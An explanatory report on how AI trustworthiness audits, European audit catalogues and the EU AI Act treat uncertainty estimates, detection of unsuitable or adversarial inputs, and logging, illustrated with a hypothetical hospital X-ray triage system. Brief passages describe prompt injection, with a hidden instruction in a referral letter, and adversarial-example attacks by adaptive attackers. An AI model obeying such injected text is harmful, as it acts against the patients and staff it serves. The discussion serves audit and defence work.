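# Uncertainty Estimates, Input Detection and Logging in AI Trustworthiness Audits

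## What does an AI trustworthiness audit examine, and where do these three controls fit?

An AI trustworthiness audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated requirements. These may come from a law, a technical standard, a guideline or an audit catalogue, which is a list for auditors that also specifies the evidence a developer must produce. Such catalogues can cover topics from privacy to energy use. Three of their technical requirements deal with cases where the system might be wrong. The system should provide a measure of uncertainty with its outputs, which is called uncertainty quantification. It should also detect inputs that it cannot handle or that someone made to mislead it. Finally, it should keep a log, an automatic, time-ordered record that people can use to work out afterwards what happened.

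In June 2018 the European Commission set up the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published draft guidelines that December and received more than 500 comments. The final version, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), contains seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. After a pilot phase in the second half of 2019, which included fifty in-depth interviews at companies, the group turned the requirements into a checklist of questions for development teams, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). In ALTAI, the three controls fall under different headings: low confidence and hostile inputs come under robustness, the quality of incoming data under transparency, and logging under both transparency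 and accountability. A team that works through the list heading by heading could easily miss that the three controls form one mechanism.

The first audit catalogues followed in 2021. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published one for cloud-based AI services in February. In July the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published a much longer one in German, now available in English as *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023). Its six dimensions of trustworthiness adapt the expert group's seven requirements. The certification company TÜV AUSTRIA presented its own catalogue that year with machine-learning researchers in Linz, and *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes how it has grown since. All three catalogues were meant to address much the same problem, that people agreed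 on the principles but hardly anyone could say what an auditor should measure.

### One X-ray, from arrival to record

A hypothetical hospital runs 10,000 chest X-rays a month through an AI system. The system labels each image urgent or routine, gives a confidence score for the label, and sorts the radiologists' worklist by urgency. Its developer built it using front-view X-rays of adults.

At 02:14 an image arrives from a portable machine at a patient's bedside. An input check first tests whether the file is a frontal chest X-ray of an adult, whether the picture is sharp enough, and how closely it resembles the images the developer used to build the system. The image narrowly passes, and the model labels it "routine" with 64% confidence. Under the hospital's fallback rule, any image that falls below 80% confidence or that the input check flags goes straight to the radiologist on duty. She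 opens this one at 02:20 and sees a partly collapsed lung. The system logs the time, the image's identifier, the model version, the result of the input check, the label, the confidence, the threshold in force, the image's route and the radiologist's decision.

Removing any one link causes a different failure. Without the input check, a toddler's X-ray or one taken from the side goes to the model like any other, and the model gives one of its two possible answers, possibly with high confidence. Without the confidence figure, a doubtful "routine" looks the same as a safe one, and the patient with the collapsed lung waits until morning. Without the fallback, the 64% is still available on a screen, but nobody opens that screen at two in the morning.

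The missing log causes no harm until three months later, when a radiologist finds another collapsed lung two days late and the hospital wants to know why. The input check may have let through an image it should have stopped, the model may have given a wrong answer with high confidence, an engineer may have lowered the threshold, or a tired doctor may have dismissed the warning. Each of these needs a different fix, and without a record the hospital can only guess which one happened.

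The controls also have drawbacks. Suppose the system cannot handle 200 of the 10,000 images, and the input check catches 90% of these, or 180 images. Suppose it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800 (the false alarm rate), or 490 images. The radiologists then get about 22 flagged images a day, and nearly three in four are false alarms. They may start to dismiss the flags without looking, or the hospital may make the check less strict and miss some of the 180. An auditor who is told that the check "detects 90% of unsuitable images" therefore also needs to know its false alarm rate.

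What an audit covers also depends on what the auditor counts as the system. Poretschkin and colleagues distinguish the model from the embedding, their term for the surrounding software that stores data, monitors inputs or acts on outputs. In their example of pedestrian detection in a car, the AI application includes the modules that check the detector's outputs for consistency, but not the route planner. In the hospital, the fallback rule and the log would very likely sit in the embedding, so an audit of the model alone would miss both.

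### What can go wrong with an input

The hospital's 80% rule makes sense only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the system gives 500 images a confidence of 80%, about 400 of those labels should be correct. If only 300 are, the hospital's threshold admits images on which the system is right 60% of the time, and nobody on the ward can tell. Good calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. Where nine in ten images are routine, a system that labels every image "routine, 90%" is perfectly calibrated but never separates the routine images from the rest.

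A figure of this kind also holds only for some range of inputs and conditions, called the application domain. Schweighofer and colleagues want developers to define it by the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for inputs, and a recipe for drawing sample cases. The recipe affects the result. In their example, a system looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. An accuracy of 80% on a simple random sample could mean that the system gets every blue part right and every red part wrong. The hospital's system could likewise fail on bedside images without the overall figure showing it.

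An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, such as the toddler's X-ray, comes from outside the application domain or is very unlike the data on which the developer built the system. Distribution shift concerns the whole stream of inputs and means that the data in use have drifted away from the development data. If bedside images rise from a tenth of the total to a third during a bad winter, the mix has changed even though each image is of a familiar type. Schweighofer and colleagues call a change in the inputs covariate shift, and a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs concept drift. The hospital would get concept drift if doctors revised their rules on which findings count as urgent. The images would look the same as before, so an input check that examines only images would not detect the change.

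All of this happens by accident, whereas somebody makes an adversarial input on purpose, to cause a wrong or forbidden output. The expert group's checklist covers one form, model evasion, in which an attacker designs an input that looks normal to a person but that the model gets wrong, for instance by altering a few pixels of a picture before uploading it. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which material the model reads contains instructions meant to make it act against the interests of its user or operator. If the hospital adds a language model that reads referral letters, a letter could contain a hidden instruction to mark the patient as urgent.

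A defence against inputs that are unsuitable by accident may fail against inputs designed to fool the system. Side-view X-rays turn up regardless of how the input check works, so its record on past side views is a fair guide to how it will handle future ones. That record is a weaker guide to attacks, because an attacker can study the check and look for inputs it misses. For example, many checks look for images unlike the training data, but an image with a few altered pixels may be very similar to that data. A check that stops 90% of accidental oddities lets 20 a month through in the hospital, which may be tolerable. But an adaptive attacker, one who knows of the defence and designs inputs with it in mind, needs to find only one kind of image that gets through and can then send it repeatedly. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore list defences against attack separately from the detection of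 OOD inputs, and an auditor has reason to ask for separate evidence on each.

### Four kinds of audit

People use "audit" for different activities. The expert group's glossary reserves it for an independent examination. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) also allows internal audits, but limits audits to outcomes, mostly after deployment, and uses "assurance" for work that also covers the development process. The wide sense of "audit" is the useful one for comparing requirements, and it includes at least four kinds.

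The cheapest approach is self-assessment by checklist, in which the developer's team answers the questions in a list such as ALTAI. One question asks whether the team has put in place "a proper procedure" for results with a low confidence score. Answering it is a good way for the team to discover that it has overlooked the matter, but the answer is unlikely to convince an outsider because the people who built the system also decide what counts as proper. The expert group's members expressly decline to guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

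To certify a management system, an outside certifier examines how an organisation runs its AI work, including who answers for risks, how staff approve changes and whether anyone reviews incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for this. The certificate applies to the organisation, so a company could hold one and still sell the hospital a badly calibrated model. Schweighofer and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the accredited certification schemes of the time dealt mainly with management practices or with single aspects of performance. They attributed this to research moving too quickly for standards to settle.

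A conformity assessment examines a particular product with a particular purpose and results in a statement that the product meets particular requirements. The EU AI Act requires this assessment for high-risk systems. Depending on the product, it may be carried out by the maker or by a notified body, which is an organisation that a state has designated for the task. To understand what a certificate means, a buyer needs to know who issued it and which list of requirements they used. Schweighofer and colleagues note that TÜV AUSTRIA's own certificate attests conformity with the company's catalogue. It is neither part of an accredited scheme nor the assessment that the Act requires.

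The last kind is technical testing by an outside party, who runs the system on new cases and counts the errors. Internal auditors have conflicts of interest, as *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* notes, but external auditors may not get the data they need. They may also be less independent if the company they audit pays them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about outside audits of the leading AI companies, discusses the risks of this arrangement in an appendix.

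These kinds overlap. A notified body may order tests, and a certifier of management systems may want to see test reports. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) similarly says that a single engagement can include ethical, legal and technical audits.

### What documents, processes and tests can show

Whatever the kind of audit, the evidence comes down to what somebody wrote, what people do and how the system behaves.

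Documents include design descriptions, risk analyses, manuals and the developer's own test reports. An auditor can use them to learn what the developer intended and to judge whether the reasoning is sound. If they set a fallback threshold of 80% without explaining why it is not 70% or 95%, that omission is itself a finding. Poretschkin and colleagues treat documentation as the basis on which assessors plan deeper investigations and tests, which seems right. The hospital's manual cannot show that the running system still uses 80%, because an engineer may have changed the setting without updating the manual.

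Evidence about processes comes from interviews, training records and observation. An auditor might spend a night in the radiology department to see whether the warning about a flagged image reaches someone with the time and authority to act on it, which no design document can establish. This would not show whether the warning was justified, because staff can follow a procedure faithfully even when the number behind the warning is worthless.

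Tests show how a system behaves, but chance partly limits what an auditor can conclude from them. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, a system must be right more than 90% of the time. If it gets 94 of 100 test cases right, the auditor cannot conclude at the customary 5% significance level that it meets the requirement, because a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well about 12% of the time by luck. With 188 correct out of 200, also 94%, this probability falls to about 3%, and the system passes. Luck becomes more of a problem when there are many requirements. If an auditor runs ten independent tests at the 5% level on a system whose true performance is exactly at the required threshold on all ten, the chance that it passes at least one by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

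A test result also applies only to the version the auditor tested and the application domain the test cases came from. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares reviews of models, of the systems around them and of company governance. It concludes that model reviews give the strongest direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but that the assurance they provide also goes out of date fastest. If the hospital's vendor replaces the model in March, January's calibration results are for a model the hospital no longer uses, though what the auditor learned from January's interviews about the night shift may still be true.

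An auditor can run some tests of the three controls in an afternoon. They can feed the toddler's X-ray into a test copy of the system and see whether it reaches a radiologist, or pick an image from last month and try to reconstruct its path from the log alone. Testing calibration takes longer because somebody first has to establish the correct label for several hundred images.

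## What do audit catalogues and voluntary frameworks ask for?

The German and Austrian audit catalogues leave developers to set and justify their own calibration requirements, even for a hospital's X-ray system. Poretschkin and colleagues say they wrote the German catalogue for every kind of AI application, and that a minimum suitable for one would be too low or too restrictive for another. For example, more mistakes are acceptable in autocomplete than in software that checks signatures on contracts. Their catalogue is therefore largely a guide to writing one's own requirements, and its usefulness depends heavily on how easy it is to write weak ones.

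The developer first rates each of the six dimensions of trustworthiness as low, medium or high, according to the damage a malfunction could cause. A dimension rated low needs no further work. Reliability can never be rated low, because if an application's errors did no harm, a program that produces random outputs could replace it. For each remaining dimension, the developer analyses the risks, sets objectives, turns these into criteria with target values, takes measures, and argues that the measures meet the criteria. Each measure has a label for the evidence an auditor should expect: a document ("Do"), a description of a process ("Pr"), a test report ("Te") or a combination.

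Developers don't have to take every measure in the catalogue. If they miss a criterion, they may still pass by recording it as a remaining risk and arguing that the risk is acceptable. Before a system goes into operation, auditors mainly judge whether the planned processes would be good enough if people followed them. The hospital's system could therefore pass before anyone has used its night-shift procedure, but an auditor who examines the system during operation should also check that the procedure works.

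### Catching inputs the system cannot handle

The catalogue covers unsuitable inputs under the heading "intercepting errors at model level". It starts with the application boundary, the edge of the application domain, which developers should express as a number where they can. For pedestrian detection, this might be the share of a person's body that is hidden from the camera. The system must give the right answer despite the disturbance when an input is inside the boundary, which the catalogue calls robustness, and must detect that it cannot handle the input when it is outside. The hospital's vendor might decide that the model must read slightly blurred images correctly and that the input check must stop anything blurrier. Deciding this in advance matters because the vendor could otherwise excuse any embarrassing error by claiming that the image was never in the domain.

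The developer then lists the kinds of input from outside the boundary that could still occur, including unlikely ones such as a person on a conveyor belt. For each kind, the developer estimates the damage if nothing stops the input, once for the worst possible output and once for a random one. In a scan for tumours, the worst output would omit the tumour. The developer also assigns at least one fallback to each kind of input and records the pairs in a table. This simple requirement is useful because an auditor can use the table to spot a detector whose warning triggers no fallback.

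Developers must also state how they will measure the detector's reliability, how many failures they will tolerate and how quickly it must respond. If the model's performance declines gradually, as it would with increasing blur, they must justify the threshold at which the detector triggers. If they cannot quantify how well their list covers the possible inputs, they must discuss whether the detector should work on kinds of input that nobody anticipated.

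In the basic test, the developer collects out-of-distribution inputs and counts how many the detector catches. Poretschkin and colleagues do not mention false alarms when describing this test. A developer may choose a metric that includes them, but could also report that the hospital's input check caught 180 of 200 unsuitable images and omit the 490 suitable images it wrongly flagged.

The extrapolation test is meant for inputs that nobody anticipated. The developer splits the existing data into groups that differ in structure, sets one group aside, retrains the model on the rest and checks whether the detector flags the missing group. The hospital's vendor, for example, could set aside all images from portable machines and see whether the detector flags them after retraining. Repeating the test with other groups would give some idea of how well the detector handles unanticipated inputs.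 This evidence is indirect, because the test examines detectors attached to retrained models rather than the detector running in the hospital, and all the test inputs come from data the developer already had.

Developers who combine several safeguards must also show that the risk of them failing together is manageable. Suppose the hospital adds a second input check, and each check misses 10% of the 200 unsuitable images that arrive in a month. If the two fail independently, about 2 images get past both. If the vendor built both from the same data, both could miss the same 20 images, and the second check would then add only false alarms. An auditor can't tell from two separate test reports which case applies, and needs to see which images each check missed.

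### Uncertainty estimates in the German catalogue

Developers may leave out an uncertainty estimate if they justify the decision in detail. If they include one, they usually can't use a neural network's default confidence score as it is. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that these scores are usually poorly calibrated and can be high even for glaring mistakes.

The developer chooses at least one metric for the quality of the estimate and sets a target range for it. One metric suggested in the catalogue is the expected calibration error, which measures the average gap between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. The catalogue sets no required value. One vendor could promise a gap of 2 percentage points and another a gap of 15, and both would meet the criterion if they kept their promises and the auditor accepted their reasons for choosing those targets. So an auditor has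 to examine the target as closely as the result. Results on subgroups are also useful, because a system for detecting people could be overconfident about those in bright clothes and still meet its overall target.

Three of the five measures for uncertainty involve only documentation, which covers any training data with their own uncertainty labels, the choice of estimation method, and any later correction of the scores. The fourth is a test of the uncertainty estimate on data that the developer used for neither training nor calibration. In the fifth, the developer deliberately triggers the fallback under real conditions. In the hospital, this would mean submitting an image on which the model is less than 80% confident and checking whether it reaches the radiologist.

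None of the five applies to the system in operation. This is surprising, because a well-calibrated system can become badly calibrated when its inputs change. Another part of the catalogue partly addresses this by calling for regular reviews of reliability, using the metrics that the developer chose earlier. But developers also decide which areas these reviews prioritize, so they could easily give calibration low priority.

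### Logs and attacks in the German catalogue

Poretschkin and colleagues cover most logging under "auditability". Developers first decide how far anyone will need to trace or reproduce an output, then describe how they store inputs, outputs, training data, model parameters and exact software package versions. If the model can give different outputs for the same input, they may also need to keep its intermediate results, or at least the random starting values that led to them. Developers set the storage period themselves, and they have to reconcile the log with data protection, which is a serious constraint for patients' X-rays.

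These records would help the hospital answer some of its questions about the collapsed lung that a radiologist found two days late. With the stored image and the saved model version, an engineer could rerun the case and recover the label and the confidence. The rerun would not show what threshold was in force that night or whether a doctor dismissed a warning, and the auditability measures don't mention recording either one. The catalogue separately lists security events to log, including changes to user rights, the insertion of relevant data and the training of a new model version. That list omits threshold changes too, though a careful developer could add them.

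Requirements on attacks are also in two places. Robustness covers adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause large errors, and ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise. The developer decides which disturbances are relevant and tests those. For example, a hospital might argue that nobody could get a manipulated image into a system on its internal network. If the auditor agreed, the audit would leave out the attack test. Even when the test is done, the robustness measures do not require an adaptive attacker.

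The section on integrity and availability covers more conventional security, such as encryption, access rights, backups and protection against malware. Some of these measures also make the model harder to attack. Keeping its parameters secret deprives an attacker of information, and limiting queries makes the system harder to probe. The attacks the section describes include adversarial examples, poisoned training data, tampering with code and floods of requests. Prompt injection is not among them, which is unsurprising in a text first published in July 2021. A hospital that uses a language model to read referral letters would therefore have to add that risk itself.

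### How many of the measures ask for a test?

The table uses the labels to count how often Poretschkin and colleagues ask for a test report and how often they accept documents or process descriptions instead. The counts are for the areas relevant to the three controls, including functional safety because it covers the fallbacks.

| Area of the catalogue | Measures | Ask for a test | Documents or processes only |
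|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncertainty estimation | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Intercepting errors at model level | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Robustness, including adversarial examples | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Functional safety, including fallbacks | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Integrity and availability, including security logging | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Auditability, including most other logging | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 56 | 18 | 38 |

The only test under integrity and availability checks how the system handles a surge of requests. None of the six auditability measures requires anyone to reconstruct a past case from the log. This seems to be a weakness, since a log can look complete in a design document and still lack a field that an investigator needs.

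These numbers are only a rough guide to how demanding the catalogue is. A single real-world test can take more work than ten documents, and established security standards already cover many of the security measures. The count of 18 may also overstate the number of separate tests, because developers can meet at least six of these measures by pointing to a test they ran for another one. The catalogue asks for more than paperwork on detecting unsuitable inputs, since half the measures call for a test and some of the tests are hard, but its treatment of logging is much closer to a paper exercise.

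### How the Austrian catalogue wants a figure proved

TÜV AUSTRIA also lets developers set the targets, but is stricter about the proof that a system meets them. Schweighofer and colleagues call the targets minimum performance requirements. Developers derive them from the system's purpose, their legal duties and a risk analysis. A statistical test on cases drawn independently from the defined application domain must then confirm that the system meets each one. The system fails unless the test gives good reason to think that it is above the minimum.

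For the system with 94 right answers out of 100 and a required accuracy of 0.9, the test calculates the probability of doing at least that well by luck. With X for the number of correct answers, this is

P(X ≥ 94) = Σ C(100, k) · 0.9ᵏ · 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 94 to k = 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick which k cases the system gets right. The sum comes to 0.117, and the system would have needed 96 correct answers to get below the limit of 0.05. For 188 out of 200 the sum is 0.032, which is only just low enough, as 187 would have failed. The same results can be put as confidence intervals. The data from the smaller test are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 88.5%, whereas for the larger test the lower limit is 90.4%.

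A good system can also fail because the sample is too small. If its true accuracy is 94%, it has about a 28% chance of passing with 100 cases and a 58% chance with 200. The chance gets close to 90% with around 400 cases. In the hospital, a radiologist has to establish the correct label for each case. If the vendor also has to prove a separate minimum for bedside images, it needs even more cases, because 400 of them would have to be bedside images.

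The required score rises further when a system has to meet several requirements. Schweighofer and colleagues want to limit the chance of any false pass across all the tests. The simplest method they describe, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests, so that ten tests with a joint limit of 5% each get a limit of 0.5%. At that level, 188 out of 200 is no longer enough, and the system needs 191. Retraining causes a related problem, because each new version needs a new test. If a vendor keeps testing new versions until one passes, the pass may be luck, so the limit on false passes has to cover successive versions too.

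This arithmetic is useful only if the test cases are really new to the system. The white paper describes an early version of a study on detecting pneumonia, which used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The researchers divided the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and validation data, and the model could use memorised features of individual patients. When the researchers later kept each patient's images in the same set, performance fell. An auditor who checked only for duplicate images would have missed the problem.

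### Unfamiliar inputs and attacks in the Austrian catalogue

Schweighofer and colleagues define an input x as out-of-distribution if p(x) ≤ ε, where p(x) is the probability density of x in the application domain and ε is a small number. In practice, developers describe the domain in words, and nobody can calculate p(x) for a chest X-ray from a written description. The auditors therefore ask developers to define the scenarios in which unsuitable inputs could occur and to collect test data for each. Developers must set the detector's threshold on one set of data and measure its performance on another, because tuning the threshold on the test data would overstate the detector's performance. They must also provide a fallback.

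Having test data for each scenario guards against a misleading average. If 180 of the hospital's 200 unsuitable images are side views and 20 are of toddlers, an input check that catches every side view but no toddlers still detects 90% overall. An auditor needs the separate figures to see that it misses every toddler image. However, the white paper describes no counterpart to the German extrapolation test, so an auditor who follows the paper learns less about scenarios that the developer did not list.

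The auditors also want developers to watch for distribution shift after certification. Measuring accuracy in use would be the obvious way to do this, but it requires correct labels, which are often slow or expensive to get. Developers can monitor the inputs instead, because there is a limit to how much damage a change in the inputs alone can do:

|error before − error after| ≤ d,

where d is a measure of the distance between the old and new distributions of inputs, running from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. If bedside images rise from a tenth of the hospital's total to a third, and each type of image otherwise stays the same, d is at most about 0.23. The average error can then rise by no more than 23 percentage points. That is a very loose limit, and the real rise may be zero. It also offers no protection against concept drift, where the correct labels themselves change.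 Schweighofer and colleagues therefore suggest using the input monitor as an alarm and then checking performance on a fresh set of labelled cases.

Their assessment of adversarial examples has three parts. Developers first work out how someone might attack the system, which generally means choosing a measure of how far an attacker may change an input. They then consider which defences are feasible. Finally, they attack the system with up-to-date methods suited to the model and its domain. If they have installed a defence, they must also measure how much it adds. Attacks of this kind solve a problem that the white paper writes as

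maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where x is the original input, y its correct label, f the model, L a measure of how wrong the output is, and δ the attacker's change. The attacker looks for the most damaging change that stays within the permitted size ε. For images, a common limit is 8/255, which can mean that no pixel moves more than 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

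This is more specific than the German catalogue because it requires an actual attack with current methods and a separate measurement of the defence. The white paper also notes that defences still struggle when an attacker has full access to the model and tailors the attack to the defence. But the approach suits small changes to images better than hostile text. A hidden sentence in a referral letter may be visible to anyone who looks for it, so a limit on the size of the change doesn't capture what makes it dangerous. In September 2025, the catalogue still left data poisoning, attacks on privacy and the misuse of language models to future work.

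### Two ideas of a good uncertainty estimate

It is not entirely clear whether TÜV AUSTRIA requires uncertainty estimates. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend them for cases that are difficult or near the edge of the application domain, but they also mention requirements for the choice of method, its evaluation and what the system does when uncertainty is high. The most natural reading is that developers may omit an estimate, but any estimate they rely on must meet these requirements.

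The two catalogues also suggest checking different qualities. The German one includes expected calibration error, which measures calibration. The Austrian white paper points out that there is usually no true uncertainty to compare an estimate with, and proposes judging the estimate by how useful it is for particular tasks. For example, it suggests checking whether the system gives its wrong answers higher uncertainty than its right ones, and whether uncertainty rises for out-of-distribution inputs.

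An estimate can pass one kind of check and fail the other. Suppose the hospital's system always gives wrong labels a confidence of 90% and right labels 95%. It separates the two perfectly, so it would do very well on the Austrian tasks, but the 80% rule would never send a wrong label to the radiologist. The system that labels every image "routine, 90%" has the opposite fault, since it is calibrated but doesn't help find the errors. The hospital needs both calibration and separation, so an auditor would do well to use checks from both catalogues and to test the threshold the hospital uses.

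The white paper covers logging only briefly, but it lists failure to log fallbacks among the typical mistakes its auditors have found, and notes that this makes it harder to trace errors and improve the model. This usefully adds to the German catalogue, whose auditability measures focus on inputs, outputs and models. The hospital could use a log of fallbacks to see which images the system passed to a person, and how often.

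### Lighter frameworks

The High-Level Expert Group's ALTAI checklist is a voluntary framework written for the developer's own team rather than for an auditor. The difference is clear from how it and the two catalogues treat the three controls.

| | Poretschkin and colleagues | Schweighofer and colleagues | ALTAI checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Metric and target range chosen by the developer; test on unused data; test of the fallback | Recommended; requirements on method, evaluation and use | Question on whether there is a procedure for results with low confidence |
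| Unsuitable inputs | Defined boundary; fallback for each kind of input; detection and extrapolation tests | Defined scenarios, each with its own test data; threshold set on separate data; fallback | Questions on the quality of incoming data |
| Attacks | Tests of disturbances that the developer judges relevant; conventional security measures | Analysis of possible attacks, assessment of defences, trial attacks | Questions on hostile inputs such as model evasion |
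| Logging | Documented storage of inputs, outputs, models and security events; no test of the log | Failure to log fallbacks counts as a typical mistake | Questions under both transparency and accountability |
| Usual evidence | Documents, descriptions of processes, test reports | Documents and statistical tests on independent data | The team's own answers |

The checklist is far quicker to complete, which may be reason enough for a small team to use it at the start of a project. But it doesn't require the team to run its detector, so the team can answer every question honestly without discovering that the detector misses toddlers.

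Other frameworks cover a single field. Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023) wrote the *FUTURE-AI* guideline for healthcare, partly because they consider the expert group's checklist too general for the particular risks of medicine. Their consortium had 117 members from 50 countries, including AI scientists, clinical researchers, ethicists and social scientists. Over two years they reviewed the literature, proposed recommendations and revised them in seven rounds of voting and comment. The guideline contains 30 best practices under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. These practices cover a medical AI tool from design to monitoring in use, and Lekadir and colleagues encourage researchers to consult them as early as the proof-of-concept stage.

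A guideline produced this way has an advantage over a catalogue from one institute or certifier because doctors and ethicists had a say in it, and they may notice problems that engineers overlook. However, its authority comes from their agreement, and a vote can show that experts want a control but not that it works. A hospital that buys a system built to the guideline therefore still needs test results for that system on images like the hospital's own.

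## What do laws and technical standards require?

The EU AI Act makes some of the audit catalogues' recommendations binding. It requires logging outright, but lists attack detection among the measures that developers must take "where appropriate". No article requires a system to report the uncertainty of its outputs.

These rules cover high-risk systems. They include systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. They also include products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside check under older EU law. Most diagnostic software is in this second group, including the hospital's X-ray system. The duties have not started yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The hospital's vendor therefore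 has nearly two years to prepare.

### The duty to log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, track its performance after sale, and monitor it in use. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces from a street camera against a watchlist. Their logs must show the period of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified it.

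The hospital's vendor has no such list. A threshold change and a radiologist's decision both seem relevant to monitoring, but the article lists neither. The draft European standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system ran as the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without recording whether a doctor had dismissed the warning about the collapsed lung.

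Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider (the Act's word for the vendor) and the deployer (its word for the hospital) to keep the logs they each control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This must be at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. At 10,000 images a month, the hospital would always hold the records of about 60,000. It started investigating the collapsed lung after three months, so it would still have the log, but it might not if a patient complained after eight months. The draft standard is stricter where harm is irreversible, and requires keeping the log until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

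The wording also leaves a small gap, because Article 12 concerns what the system is able to record and the storage duties cover only logs that exist. So an auditor should check that the hospital has switched logging on.

### Attacks and other unsuitable inputs

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph requires systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. Whether a system needs a detector therefore depends on the circumstances, and the vendor judges this first, as it does under the German catalogue.

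The draft standard for this paragraph, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), repeats the condition "where appropriate". If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft also defines detection broadly, so it can be based on monitoring, the system's behaviour, characteristics of the data or deviations from expected operation. A check that stops a manipulated X-ray before the model processes it would count, and apparently so would a report the next morning that the model's outputs had looked odd overnight. That report could come too late for a patient with a collapsed lung, so an auditor has to ask when detection happens and what is done in response.

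The Act does not explicitly require systems to detect inputs that are unsuitable by accident, such as the toddler's X-ray. Article 15(4) requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible means. Recital 75, which is not binding, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation outside predetermined boundaries. This is close to the application boundary and fallback in the German catalogue. A vendor could instead write in the manual that the system is for adults only. Article 13 supports this approach, because it requires the instructions to include specifications for input data when appropriate, but the manual helps only if the person operating the portable machine has read it.

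### Confidence in Articles 13 and 14

Under Article 13, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and the instructions must state its accuracy and any known circumstances that affect it. This information is about averages, so even if a system's stated accuracy of 94% is correct, a radiologist can't tell from it whether the output for a particular image is among the 6% that are wrong.

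Article 14 deals more directly with individual cases. The people who oversee a system must be able to notice anomalies, interpret outputs correctly, disregard outputs, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A confidence score would obviously help with all of this, but the article doesn't specify what means to use.

This gives vendors an odd incentive to remove confidence scores. Staff must be able to interpret any score the system displays, so an auditor can object to a system that states 80% confidence and is right 60% of the time. If the vendor removes the score, the auditor must instead argue that nobody can oversee the system properly without one, which is much harder.

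### Are uncertainty estimates needed anyway?

*The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, 2024) proposes requiring developers to use uncertainty estimation when they train and evaluate general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots.

Their argument starts from Article 9, on risk management. Providers should always treat wrong outputs as a foreseeable risk, and a threshold on confidence can help separate wrong outputs from right ones. The same estimate then helps with the articles that follow:

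- Under Article 10, on data, it can point to problems in the training set. High model uncertainty suggests gaps in the data, whereas high data uncertainty suggests ambiguous or wrong labels.
- Under Articles 11 and 12, developers can include calibration plots in the documentation and record the confidence of each output in the log.
- Under Articles 13 and 14, users can see which outputs deserve a second look.
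- Under Article 15, it can reveal errors and out-of-distribution inputs, and serve as a rough measure of accuracy for each single case.

This is a good argument that the estimates are useful, but it doesn't show that the law requires them. A radiologist who reads every image promptly and treats the AI label as a second opinion can catch the system's errors without a score, which seems to satisfy Article 14. In the example hospital, however, the label determines whether anyone looks at the image before morning, and it is hard to see how staff could oversee the system without some measure of its uncertainty. Whether the law requires an estimate therefore depends on how people use the system, which an auditor has to establish case by case.

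The argument also depends on the estimates being reliable. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova concede that this isn't guaranteed under distribution shift, and that wrong outputs can come with high certainty. They note that large language models often assign similarly high confidence to right and wrong answers. A bad estimate could be worse for oversight than no estimate, because a doctor may trust a wrong label more when "95%" appears beside it. They also suggest that uncertainty estimates would help expose misuse, such as tricking a chatbot into producing fake news. This goes too far, because a model can write a false story on request with very low uncertainty about which words come next.

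Articles 9 to 15 apply in full to a general-purpose model only when it is part of a high-risk system, although the Act encourages providers of other systems to follow them voluntarily. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, mainly on documentation, and must also evaluate and adversarially test models that pose a "systemic risk".

### Does the Act punish developers for measuring uncertainty?

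The dilemma in the title is that a developer who adds a safety measure could face stricter rules. The Act presumes that a model could pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Some methods of estimating uncertainty need a lot of extra training. In an ensemble, the developer trains the same network several times, typically five, and measures how much the copies disagree. If one copy takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, five take 1.5 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova worry that the stricter rules will discourage developers from using such methods.

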